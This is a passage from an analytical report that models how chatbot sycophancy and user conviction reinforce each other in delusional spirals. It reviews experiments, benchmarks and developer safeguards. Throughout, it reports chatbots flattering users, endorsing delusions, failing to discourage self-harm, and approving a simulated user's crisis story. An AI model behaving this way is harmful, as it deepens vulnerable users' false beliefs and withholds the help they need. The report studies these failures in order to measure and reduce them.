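Finally, the fitted model groups together all chatbot replies that don't endorse the delusion, so it treats a correction the same as a neutral reply. If corrections make users less likely to endorse the delusion, they lower the baseline, and the chatbot's endorsements look more influential than they would compared with neutral replies alone. If corrections provoke users into defending the belief, they raise the baseline, and endorsements look less influential. Either is possible, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

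The estimate of 0.33 for L at the rates seen in the logs could therefore be too high or too low. Better labels and separate baselines would reduce some of the errors, but only an experiment can rule out a common cause.

### How the chatbot responds to certainty

The chatbot's half of the loop is easier to test than the user's half. A researcher can send the same message a thousand times, change one word, or delete one reply from a conversation and replay the rest, without harming anyone.

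In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied how certain the user sounded while keeping the claim the same. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten more versions that asserted or denied the claim with different wording. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two language models scored every reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, adding up marks for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, matching the user's preferences and seeking validation.

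The estimates below are in log-odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to the average prompt.

| Wording | Example | Estimate | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is al dente pasta better than soft pasta? | −2.93 | – |
| Plain statement | Al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Belief | I believe that al dente pasta is better. | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Conviction | I am convinced that al dente pasta is better. | 0.82 | 0.10 |

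Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy increases with each step up in the certainty the user expresses. The increases become much smaller as certainty rises, which suggests a saturating response. The upper limit of the scoring scale does not explain this, because no reply scored above 11 and the median score was 1.

The order of the middle rows is debatable. "I believe that" often softens a claim in ordinary English, so a plain statement may express more certainty than a statement of belief. The chatbots may have been responding to the mention of a person who holds the view. The step from belief to conviction best isolates a change in certainty, and it raises the odds of a higher score by only about 11%. If that figure is typical, g_b, the user's influence on the chatbot, is positive but small once the user asserts the belief.

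Sycophancy was close to zero in reply to questions and jumped when the user made a statement instead. This resembles the filter that gives a loop an S-shaped response and lets indifference be stable, because a curious person who asks a question gets a balanced answer and only a believer who asserts the claim gets agreement. However, the experiment tested only one wording below the jump, so it can't show whether the curve is flat there, as an S-shape requires. Convinced people also ask questions. Brooks received reassurance when he asked for reality checks, though this followed a long conversation history, which these single-message tests don't include.

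The three models differed far more than the wordings of belief and conviction did. GPT-4o's odds of a higher score were nearly five times those of GPT-5. The statistical analysis gives each model one constant and assumes that all three respond to wording in the same way, so it cannot show whether the models differ in w, which does not affect the loop gain, in g_b, which does, or in both. Fitting a separate slope for each model to the same replies would show which parameters differ.

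### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* tests models on real conversations between users and chatbots, whereas most earlier benchmarks for delusions relied on simulated ones. It uses 589 histories containing 12,591 messages. The researchers divided the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. For each user message in a window, they gave the model everything before it and recorded one new reply. They then discarded the reply and built the next test from the original transcript. The user's later messages therefore can't respond to the model under test, which breaks the feedback loop.

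Every model the team tested showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original replies, but all still showed some. Larger models, newer models and models with more time to reason were not consistently better.

The most useful result for modelling is that GPT-5.4 produced delusional content more often and discouraged violence less often when the researchers gave it more of the preceding conversation. The accumulated content of earlier turns did not fully explain this change. Mehta and colleagues define the chatbot's self-influence as depending on its earlier endorsements, so the length of the conversation seems to have an effect of its own.

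Together with the results on wording, this suggests that the chatbot's validation levels off as the user sounds surer but rises as the conversation gets longer. The equations used so far have constant coefficients, so they would not reproduce the rise. A modeller who measured GPT-5.4 only in new chats would underestimate its validation late in a long one. It is less clear whether the loop gain also rises, because a longer history might add the same amount of validation for every user or might make the chatbot more responsive to conviction.

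Replaying conversations with edited histories could settle this and also test the claim that chatbots sustain delusions mainly by staying consistent with themselves. A researcher could keep all the user's messages and replace the chatbot's delusional replies with neutral ones, then do the reverse. If the chatbot's own replies influence it more than the user's messages do, replacing its replies should reduce new endorsements more. Users sometimes refer to what the chatbot has said, so the replacements would have to fit those references for the edited history to make sense.

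### Differences between interfaces and versions

Most tests of chatbots use an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. Ordinary users type into a website or app, where the company may add instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared these two kinds of access for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

The 14 opening prompts were about conspiracies, mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience, and another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Each prompt started one 20-turn conversation per model and interface, for 56 conversations in all. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as escalation, and four helpful ones, such as pushback. Their grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours.

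GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the difference was smaller. A gain measured through the API could therefore be too high for GPT-4o and too low for GPT-5, and no fixed correction would work for both.

On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, although GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn. The two referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. An average over the conversation would hide this difference, which matters because a chatbot whose referrals decline suggests outside help least often to users who have been escalating for longest.

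Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with the August results of Sam Paech, who created the benchmark they had adapted. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. A silent update is a more likely explanation than a difference in procedure, because GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

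Later generations are not always less sycophantic either. Keough found that sycophancy rose sharply from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 and then fell. The best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42 on his five-point scale, compared with 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Estimates of the chatbot's parameters therefore need a date and an interface as well as a model name.

These conversations do not isolate g_b, because Kirgis and colleagues observed the whole loop with a simulated user, Kimi K2, that responded to each chatbot. If a conversation escalated early, the chatbot had a more agitated user to answer later. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, without memory of earlier ones, and suspect that memory would make matters worse.

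### How validation changes people's confidence

An experiment that measures the user's half of the loop has to vary what the chatbot says and record how sure people are before and after. Batista and Griffiths did this with 557 participants recruited online. Each tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people who see this example tend to think of narrower rules, such as numbers that increase by two.

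In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first round, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sets. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and gave the chatbot different instructions for each group. All the sets were supposed to obey the true rule. If a participant's hypothesis was "increases by two", one version of the chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits the hypothesis, and another might offer 2, 8, 14, which contradicts it.

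Each participant received two sets of ratings from the chatbot between their own first and last ratings, so the last column divides the total change by two. The paper does not include this step.

| Sets from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) | Change per set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 | +2.7 |
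| Chosen to contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 | −10.3 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 | −28.4 |

The unmodified chatbot raised participants' confidence without being told to agree, and its effect was statistically equivalent to that of the chatbot instructed to confirm. Participants who received random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot, but became far less sure of themselves. In a fifth group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to choose, 11.8% found the rule.

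The per-set figures are the closest available estimate of g_u, the chatbot's influence on the user, but the equations use log-odds. A rise of 9.5 points over two sets is 0.19 log-odds per set for a participant who began at 50%, and 0.38 for one who began at 80%. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the Bayesian user gained 0.405 log-odds from each supportive reply, which is larger than most of these values but not vastly larger.

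Several things limit what the number means. Participants could change their hypothesis between rounds, so the ratings do not follow one belief. This matters most in the group with random sets, where participants repeatedly had to abandon one hypothesis and rate another. The supportive replies were also examples that fitted the hypothesis, which a reasonable person would count as evidence, so praise alone might have a different effect. The change also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points in the group whose average change was 9.5 points.

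Dropout also differed between groups, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who left were the most discouraged, the true fall in confidence was larger than measured. Dropout could hardly reverse the difference of more than 60 points between those groups.

Contradiction moved confidence about twice as far as confirmation did. In this task one counterexample can refute a hypothesis, so the ratio may be much smaller for a belief that the user can defend by reinterpreting the evidence. Confidence that starts high also has less room to rise than to fall. The user's self-influence measures how long each effect lasts, and three rounds are too few to estimate it.

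Other experiments involve beliefs that matter more to people, but they don't measure the change per reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. This supports a positive g_u outside number games, but only shows the direction of the effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which suggests that g_u might grow with use, since people give more weight to a source they trust. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme and more firmly held attitudes.

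By the end of a three-week experiment with a census-representative sample of Americans, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. These results are more relevant to f, the pull from other people, than to g_u, which the experiment did not estimate for a particular belief. The pull from other people would weaken if users took fewer of their ideas to friends. That weakening takes weeks to appear, so a five-minute experiment, the median length of the number task, would measure the loop gain without it.

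### Simulated users

With simulated users, researchers can run both halves of the loop together, in as many conversations as they can pay for. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, ten for each pairing of a user persona with a chatbot persona. The user's first message was always about coworkers who had gone to lunch without inviting the user. A third copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

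The researchers then predicted each speaker's rating from the other's previous one, controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and the speaker's own earlier rating. On the scale of the analysis, an extra point of paranoia from the chatbot predicted a change of 0.374 in the user's next rating, and an extra point from the user predicted a change of 0.450 in the chatbot's. Their product is 0.168. By this report's own calculation from the formula for L, disturbances would grow if both self-influences were above about 0.59. For comparison, a little more than half of GPT-4o-mini's paranoia would need to carry over from one turn to the next in each role.

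Controlling for position in the conversation removes any rise common to all the conversations. The researchers also assigned the personas, so differences between pairings come from the instructions and not from an outside event. But the same model wrote both sides and rated them, so any quirk in how it writes or recognises paranoia could strengthen the apparent link.

The more basic limit is that a simulated user is itself a chatbot. Training has made chatbots agreeable, so a simulated user may accept its partner's suggestions more readily than a person would, which would make the estimate of g_u too high. The estimate could also be too low if the simulated user's instructions hold it to its persona more firmly than a person holds to a mood. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can reveal little about human thinking and present them as evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts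 to paranoia.

A simulated user also has no life outside the chat. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help until it agreed to call a crisis line. The user then kept chatting while it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, and GPT-5 replied approvingly. Graders scoring help referral would count this as a success. With a real person, the referral would have mattered because it would have brought in other people and probably ended the conversation.

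### Measuring both halves together

Researchers could estimate all four influences in one experiment with real people, using a harmless belief, such as a guess about which of two invented companies will succeed. The design below combines methods from the studies above.

1. Participants discuss the belief with a chatbot and rate their confidence before and after every reply.
2. At each turn the chatbot writes its natural reply, which the researchers score for validation and do not show.
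3. The participant sees a reply whose level of validation the researchers have drawn at random from several levels. Chance decides the level, so a mood or topic can't explain the average change in confidence that follows. The size of the change gives g_u, and the rate at which it disappears over later turns gives s_u.
4. The researchers send the chatbot edited copies of the same conversation. In some, the participant's latest message sounds more or less certain, and in others the chatbot's previous reply is more or less approving. The resulting differences in validation give g_b and s_b.
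5. A separate group talks to the chatbot with its natural replies. The researchers compare where that group's confidence settles with the level that the four estimates predict.

The last step matters because the researchers cut the loop to get their estimates. People may respond to a chatbot's consistent personality over many turns, and not only to its latest reply. If so, randomizing the level of validation would remove this effect, and the separate group would end up more certain than predicted.

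The number task gives a rough idea of how large such an experiment would need to be. If its two sets acted independently, the standard deviation of 20.5 points implies about 14.5 per reply. Measuring a five-point difference between two levels of validation, with a standard error of half a point, would then take about 3,400 ratings, or 20 each from 170 people. Self-influence requires more precision, because if s_u is 0.9, an error of 0.02 changes the rate of fading by a fifth, and L by about as much.

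Results for invented companies might not apply to delusions. Batista and Griffiths say the same about their number task, where little was at stake. They suggest that deeply held beliefs could be harder to shift, or that chatbots could affirm them more strongly because companies train chatbots to avoid offending users. People also hold on to such beliefs for longer, which would raise s_u and could put L above 1 even if each reply had less effect.

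Running the same experiment on delusional beliefs would mean assigning some people to a chatbot that encourages them. Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical, and it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent to becoming deluded. Software updates are a partial substitute. The date of an update doesn't depend on any one user's state of mind, so a change in users' messages just afterwards is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than an ordinary sequence of messages in a log. However, an update reaches many users at once, often alongside news coverage, and unannounced updates are hard to date.

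A trial could also reduce validation, which is safer than increasing it. Dohnány and colleagues call for controlled, ethically approved studies with patients. Researchers could randomly give some consenting users a more restrained chatbot while the others kept the one they already used, so that nobody received more validation than before. They would still have to intervene if someone in the comparison group became seriously unwell. Those interventions would cut short the conversations in which the loop was strongest, making the estimated gain too low.

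## Comparing safeguards by the parameter they change

A trial of a more restrained chatbot would show whether restraint helps, but "restraint" covers several changes that act on different parts of the loop. With outside contact included, the loop gain is L = g_u·g_b / ((1−s_u+f)(1−s_b)). Most proposed safeguards change one term in this formula or one of the constant pushes, u and w.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Expected effect |
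|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | User's influence on the chatbot, g_b, and often its constant validation, w | A lower g_b reduces L; a lower w reduces only the level at which conviction settles |
| Standing instructions to the chatbot | Mostly w | The chatbot starts each reply from a more cautious baseline |
| Training to recover after a bad reply | Chatbot's self-influence, s_b | Earlier endorsements fade faster |
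| Clearing the context or stored memory | No parameter | Removes built-up influence once |
| Warning the user | Chatbot's influence on the user, g_u | Each reply moves the user less |
| Taking a break | No parameter | Conviction fades while the chatbot is silent, if s_u is below 1 |
| Referral to other people | Pull from other people, f, and the push u | Conviction fades faster and settles elsewhere |

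Halving g_u or g_b always halves L. Halving s_b reduces L by more than half only if s_b is above two thirds, because L depends on the rate of fading, 1−s_b. In the chat logs, the chatbot's self-influence, s_b, was about 0.81 at the observed rates of endorsement but only 0.42 at the average pair's fixed point. Recovery training should therefore matter most in conversations that already contain many endorsements.

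### Halving each influence in the fitted model

The model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to 19 people's logs allows a more specific comparison. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of lasting topics are this report's own. They use the pair described earlier, whose four strengths and two baselines are all half a standard deviation above average and which has only a high fixed point.

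Each row below halves one influence and leaves everything else unchanged. The first percentage in each pair is the user's.

| Influence halved | Average pair | Pair half a standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6%, 12% | 86%, 98% |
| User to chatbot | 6%, 11% | 85%, 95% |
| Chatbot to user | 6%, 12% | 31%, 94% |
| User to self | 6%, 12% | 30%, 94% |
| Chatbot to self | 6%, 9% | 16%, 20% or 77%, 73% |

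Halving either cross-influence leaves the higher pair without a low fixed point because the chatbot's self-influence is enough to drive up its endorsement of the delusion. Even if the user never endorsed the delusion, the chatbot's endorsement would climb to 85%, although it would take about 85 replies to pass 50%.

The user's level depends much more on which influence is halved. A warning that halved the chatbot's effect on the user would reduce the user's endorsements from 86% to 31%, but the chatbot would still endorse the delusion in nearly every reply. Scoring only the chatbot's replies would therefore make the warning look almost useless. Halving the user's self-influence, as regular contact with sceptical friends might, has nearly the same effect as the warning.

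Only halving the chatbot's self-influence creates a low level for both speakers. A new conversation starts below that level and settles there. In another case of hysteresis, the change does not bring down a conversation that has already escalated, because a stable high level remains at 77% and 73%. (With the paper's rounded fading rate of 0.27, the chatbot's high level is 75%.)

However, cutting the chatbot's self-influence by slightly more than half would bring escalated conversations down too. The low level appears after a cut of about 30%, and the high level disappears after a cut of about 52%. Halving the chatbot's self-influence together with either cross-influence would also work. It leaves only a low level, at 15% and 16% or at 13% and 19%, depending on which cross-influence is halved.

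Safeguards that don't create a low level can still delay escalation. The chatbot passes 50% at about the 19th exchange, but halving its effect on the user delays this to about the 23rd, and halving the user's effect on the chatbot delays it to about the 30th. Most conversations in the logs ended well before that, so training against sycophancy could prevent many escalations without changing where a very long conversation ends up.

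The chatbot's baseline matters more in the fitted model than w does in the linear equations, because it helps determine which fixed points exist. Lowering the baseline from 10% to 7% gives the higher pair a low level, and standing instructions could plausibly make a change of that size. Removing the high level would require lowering the baseline much further, to about 2%.

### Clearing the context

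In the fitted model, deleting the conversation history is a complete remedy for the chatbot's self-influence, because the model resets both speakers to zero when a new conversation begins. In practice, a convinced user probably carries some of the belief into the new conversation.

Suppose the higher pair is at 86% and 98%, and the chatbot loses all its context while the user keeps the influence that has built up. The probability that the chatbot endorses the delusion is 30% in its first reply, then 42%, 51%, 60% and 69% in the next four, while the user's probability never falls below about 76%. The user's messages push the chatbot back toward its earlier level within a few exchanges.

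The same deletion works if training has also halved the chatbot's self-influence. Starting from 77% and 73%, the pair now falls slowly toward the low level, with the user still at 58% in the 15th message after the deletion. A break or a conversation with a friend during this period would speed up the decline.

### If a lasting topic explains part of the self-influence

All these results depend on an estimate of the chatbot's self-influence that lasting topics have probably inflated. If such topics account for half of the estimate, recovery training that halves the rest would reduce the total by only a quarter. Creating a low level requires a 30% reduction, so recovery training, which looks best in the table, would fail for this pair. Changing the subject might then work better than training the chatbot to depart from its earlier replies. Before relying on recovery training, a developer could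 measure the chatbot's actual self-influence by replaying conversations with its endorsements edited out, as proposed earlier.

### Training against sycophancy

Developers have worked longest on the user's influence on the chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company was revising how it used feedback, to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction in future training. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

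Newer models did better in later tests. Anthropic tested its models by having one Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. The 20-turn audit by Kirgis and colleagues found less harmful behaviour in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. Both tests measure an effect over many turns, but neither shows which parameter changed.

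*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, April 2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is relevant because many of the delusions in the logs had mystical themes.

Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic used the ways users pushed back to write artificial training scenarios about relationships. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions and also improved on other subjects. The company says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changes between models. The comparison also covered only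 one new reply per conversation, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last over further replies.

### Recovery after a bad reply

Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after writing a harmful message, not only whether it avoids writing one, because some bad replies are inevitable across billions of messages a week. They also point out a conflict with research on making language models more self-consistent, which is useful only when the earlier reply was right.

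Prefilling comes closest to testing recovery. Researchers give a model part of an existing conversation, and it continues as if the earlier replies were its own. Anthropic did this with a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

These models also did very well in the audits. A chatbot can apparently become much less likely to start a spiral while remaining poor at leaving one, which is what two stable levels would produce. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different conversations and the company did not select only conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction.

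Recovery also depends on the subject. In prefilled conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes the weaker results on sycophancy to a trade-off with warmth. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

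Improvement on one parameter doesn't guarantee improvement on another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefilling. The prefilling measure covers more than delusions, so it is only indirect evidence about s_b.

*DelusionEval* tests models by asking for a new reply to real conversation histories full of delusional replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 15.6%. GPT-5.4's lower rate could reflect a lower baseline, less influence from the user, or better recovery. Because the test discards each new reply, these figures cannot show whether one good reply makes another more likely.

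### Long conversations and memory

In *DelusionEval*, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and 41.1% of the time when it received 350 more messages of history. For GPT-5.4, a further 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

Stored memory can have a similar effect. MIT LIDS, an engineering laboratory, describes research in which personalization features made chatbots more agreeable. The researchers suggest detecting replies that mirror the user too closely and letting users limit personalization in long conversations. These are still proposals, so nobody yet knows how much they would reduce g_b or s_b.

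OpenAI has tried using memory as a safeguard. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a later conversation raises a related concern. In the model, a safety summary would carry caution from one chat into the next, unlike ordinary memory, which carries validation.

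OpenAI reports that, in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, and the high-risk scenarios were simulated. The work doesn't cover delusions, for which the notes would be harder to write because a false belief can develop without any message that signals immediate danger.

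### Instructions, banners and tests of single replies

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows why tests of single replies are not enough. Opus 5 responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that indicated a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 69% of simulated multi-turn conversations. Part of the gap arises because one bad reply is enough to fail a whole conversation. At 99.3% per reply, a ten-reply conversation would still succeed about 93% of the time if failures were independent, so the longer conversations probably also made each reply harder to get right.

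On Claude.ai, where the chatbot receives extra standing instructions, the figure for whole conversations rose from 69% to 90% (±9 points for each estimate). These instructions apply to every reply, so they act mainly on the chatbot's baseline, which fits the earlier finding that a modest change in baseline can matter.

For disordered eating, Anthropic gives percentages for single replies but describes longer conversations only in words. In those conversations, Opus 5 more often calculated calorie totals and body mass index while trying to convince users that their behaviour was dangerous, against the advice of eating disorder experts. A count of harmless single replies can miss this kind of failure.

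Claude.ai also has a classifier that checks for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with helplines. To provide the banner, Anthropic has worked with a company whose helpline network covers more than 170 countries. The banner could increase f, the pull from other people, but only if the user contacts someone. The post gives no figures for how many users do.

All these measurements concern what chatbots write, and none estimates how much a safeguard changes a user's conviction. Developers' results are therefore of little use for judging warnings, breaks or referrals, which work mainly by affecting the user. The evidence that warnings reduce spirals still comes from simulations such as those by Chandra and colleagues.

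### When users adapt

The halving calculation assumes that the other parameters stay the same, but a user who wants agreement can press for it. The doubling of sycophancy under pushback suggests that pressing sometimes works. If training halves the chatbot's response to each expression of certainty and the user then expresses twice as much certainty, the loop gain returns to its original value.

Users can also switch to a more agreeable chatbot, and companies have reason to worry that they will. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tested several versions of the April 2025 update on users and favoured the one they returned to most often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. OpenAI later withdrew it and restored the March version, which also had problems with sycophancy. A safeguard that reduces g_b for every user who stays may do little for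 the most convinced users if they are the ones who leave.

### When contradiction strengthens the belief

Replacing agreement with blunt contradiction can make the loop worse. Suppose a chatbot disagrees more strongly as the user grows surer, which makes g_b negative. If the user responds to disagreement by defending the belief more firmly, g_u is negative too. Their product is then positive, so the user and chatbot can escalate through argument as they could through agreement.

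The fitted model can't show how often this happens because it doesn't separate corrections from neutral replies. Anthropic suggests that its newer models handle long conversations about suicide better partly because they acknowledge users' beliefs empathetically without reinforcing them. That approach would aim for a g_b near zero rather than a strongly negative one.

### When the average hides the users at risk

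It would be hard to choose a good safeguard by its effect on the average pair. In the halving table, the average user stays at 6% under every change, and the chatbot's level ranges only from 9% to 12%. The same changes leave the higher pair anywhere from 16% and 20% to 85% and 95%. To see the difference, a developer would have to test pairs near the threshold, with separate tests for new and escalated conversations.

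One way to reach those users is to intervene only when a conversation begins to escalate. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested this kind of safeguard, which adjusts the chatbot's replies to the current state of the conversation, and found that it reduced the growth of delusion-related language over the turns. In the model, such a safeguard lowers g_b most when the user's conviction is high and has little effect on ordinary conversations.

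It also requires a reliable detector. Mehta and colleagues warn that their labelling method is not accurate enough to screen users or automate enforcement, and that it may misread religious, fictional or joking statements. After a false alarm, gently changing the chatbot's tone would do little harm, but suspending an account or alerting a relative could do a great deal.
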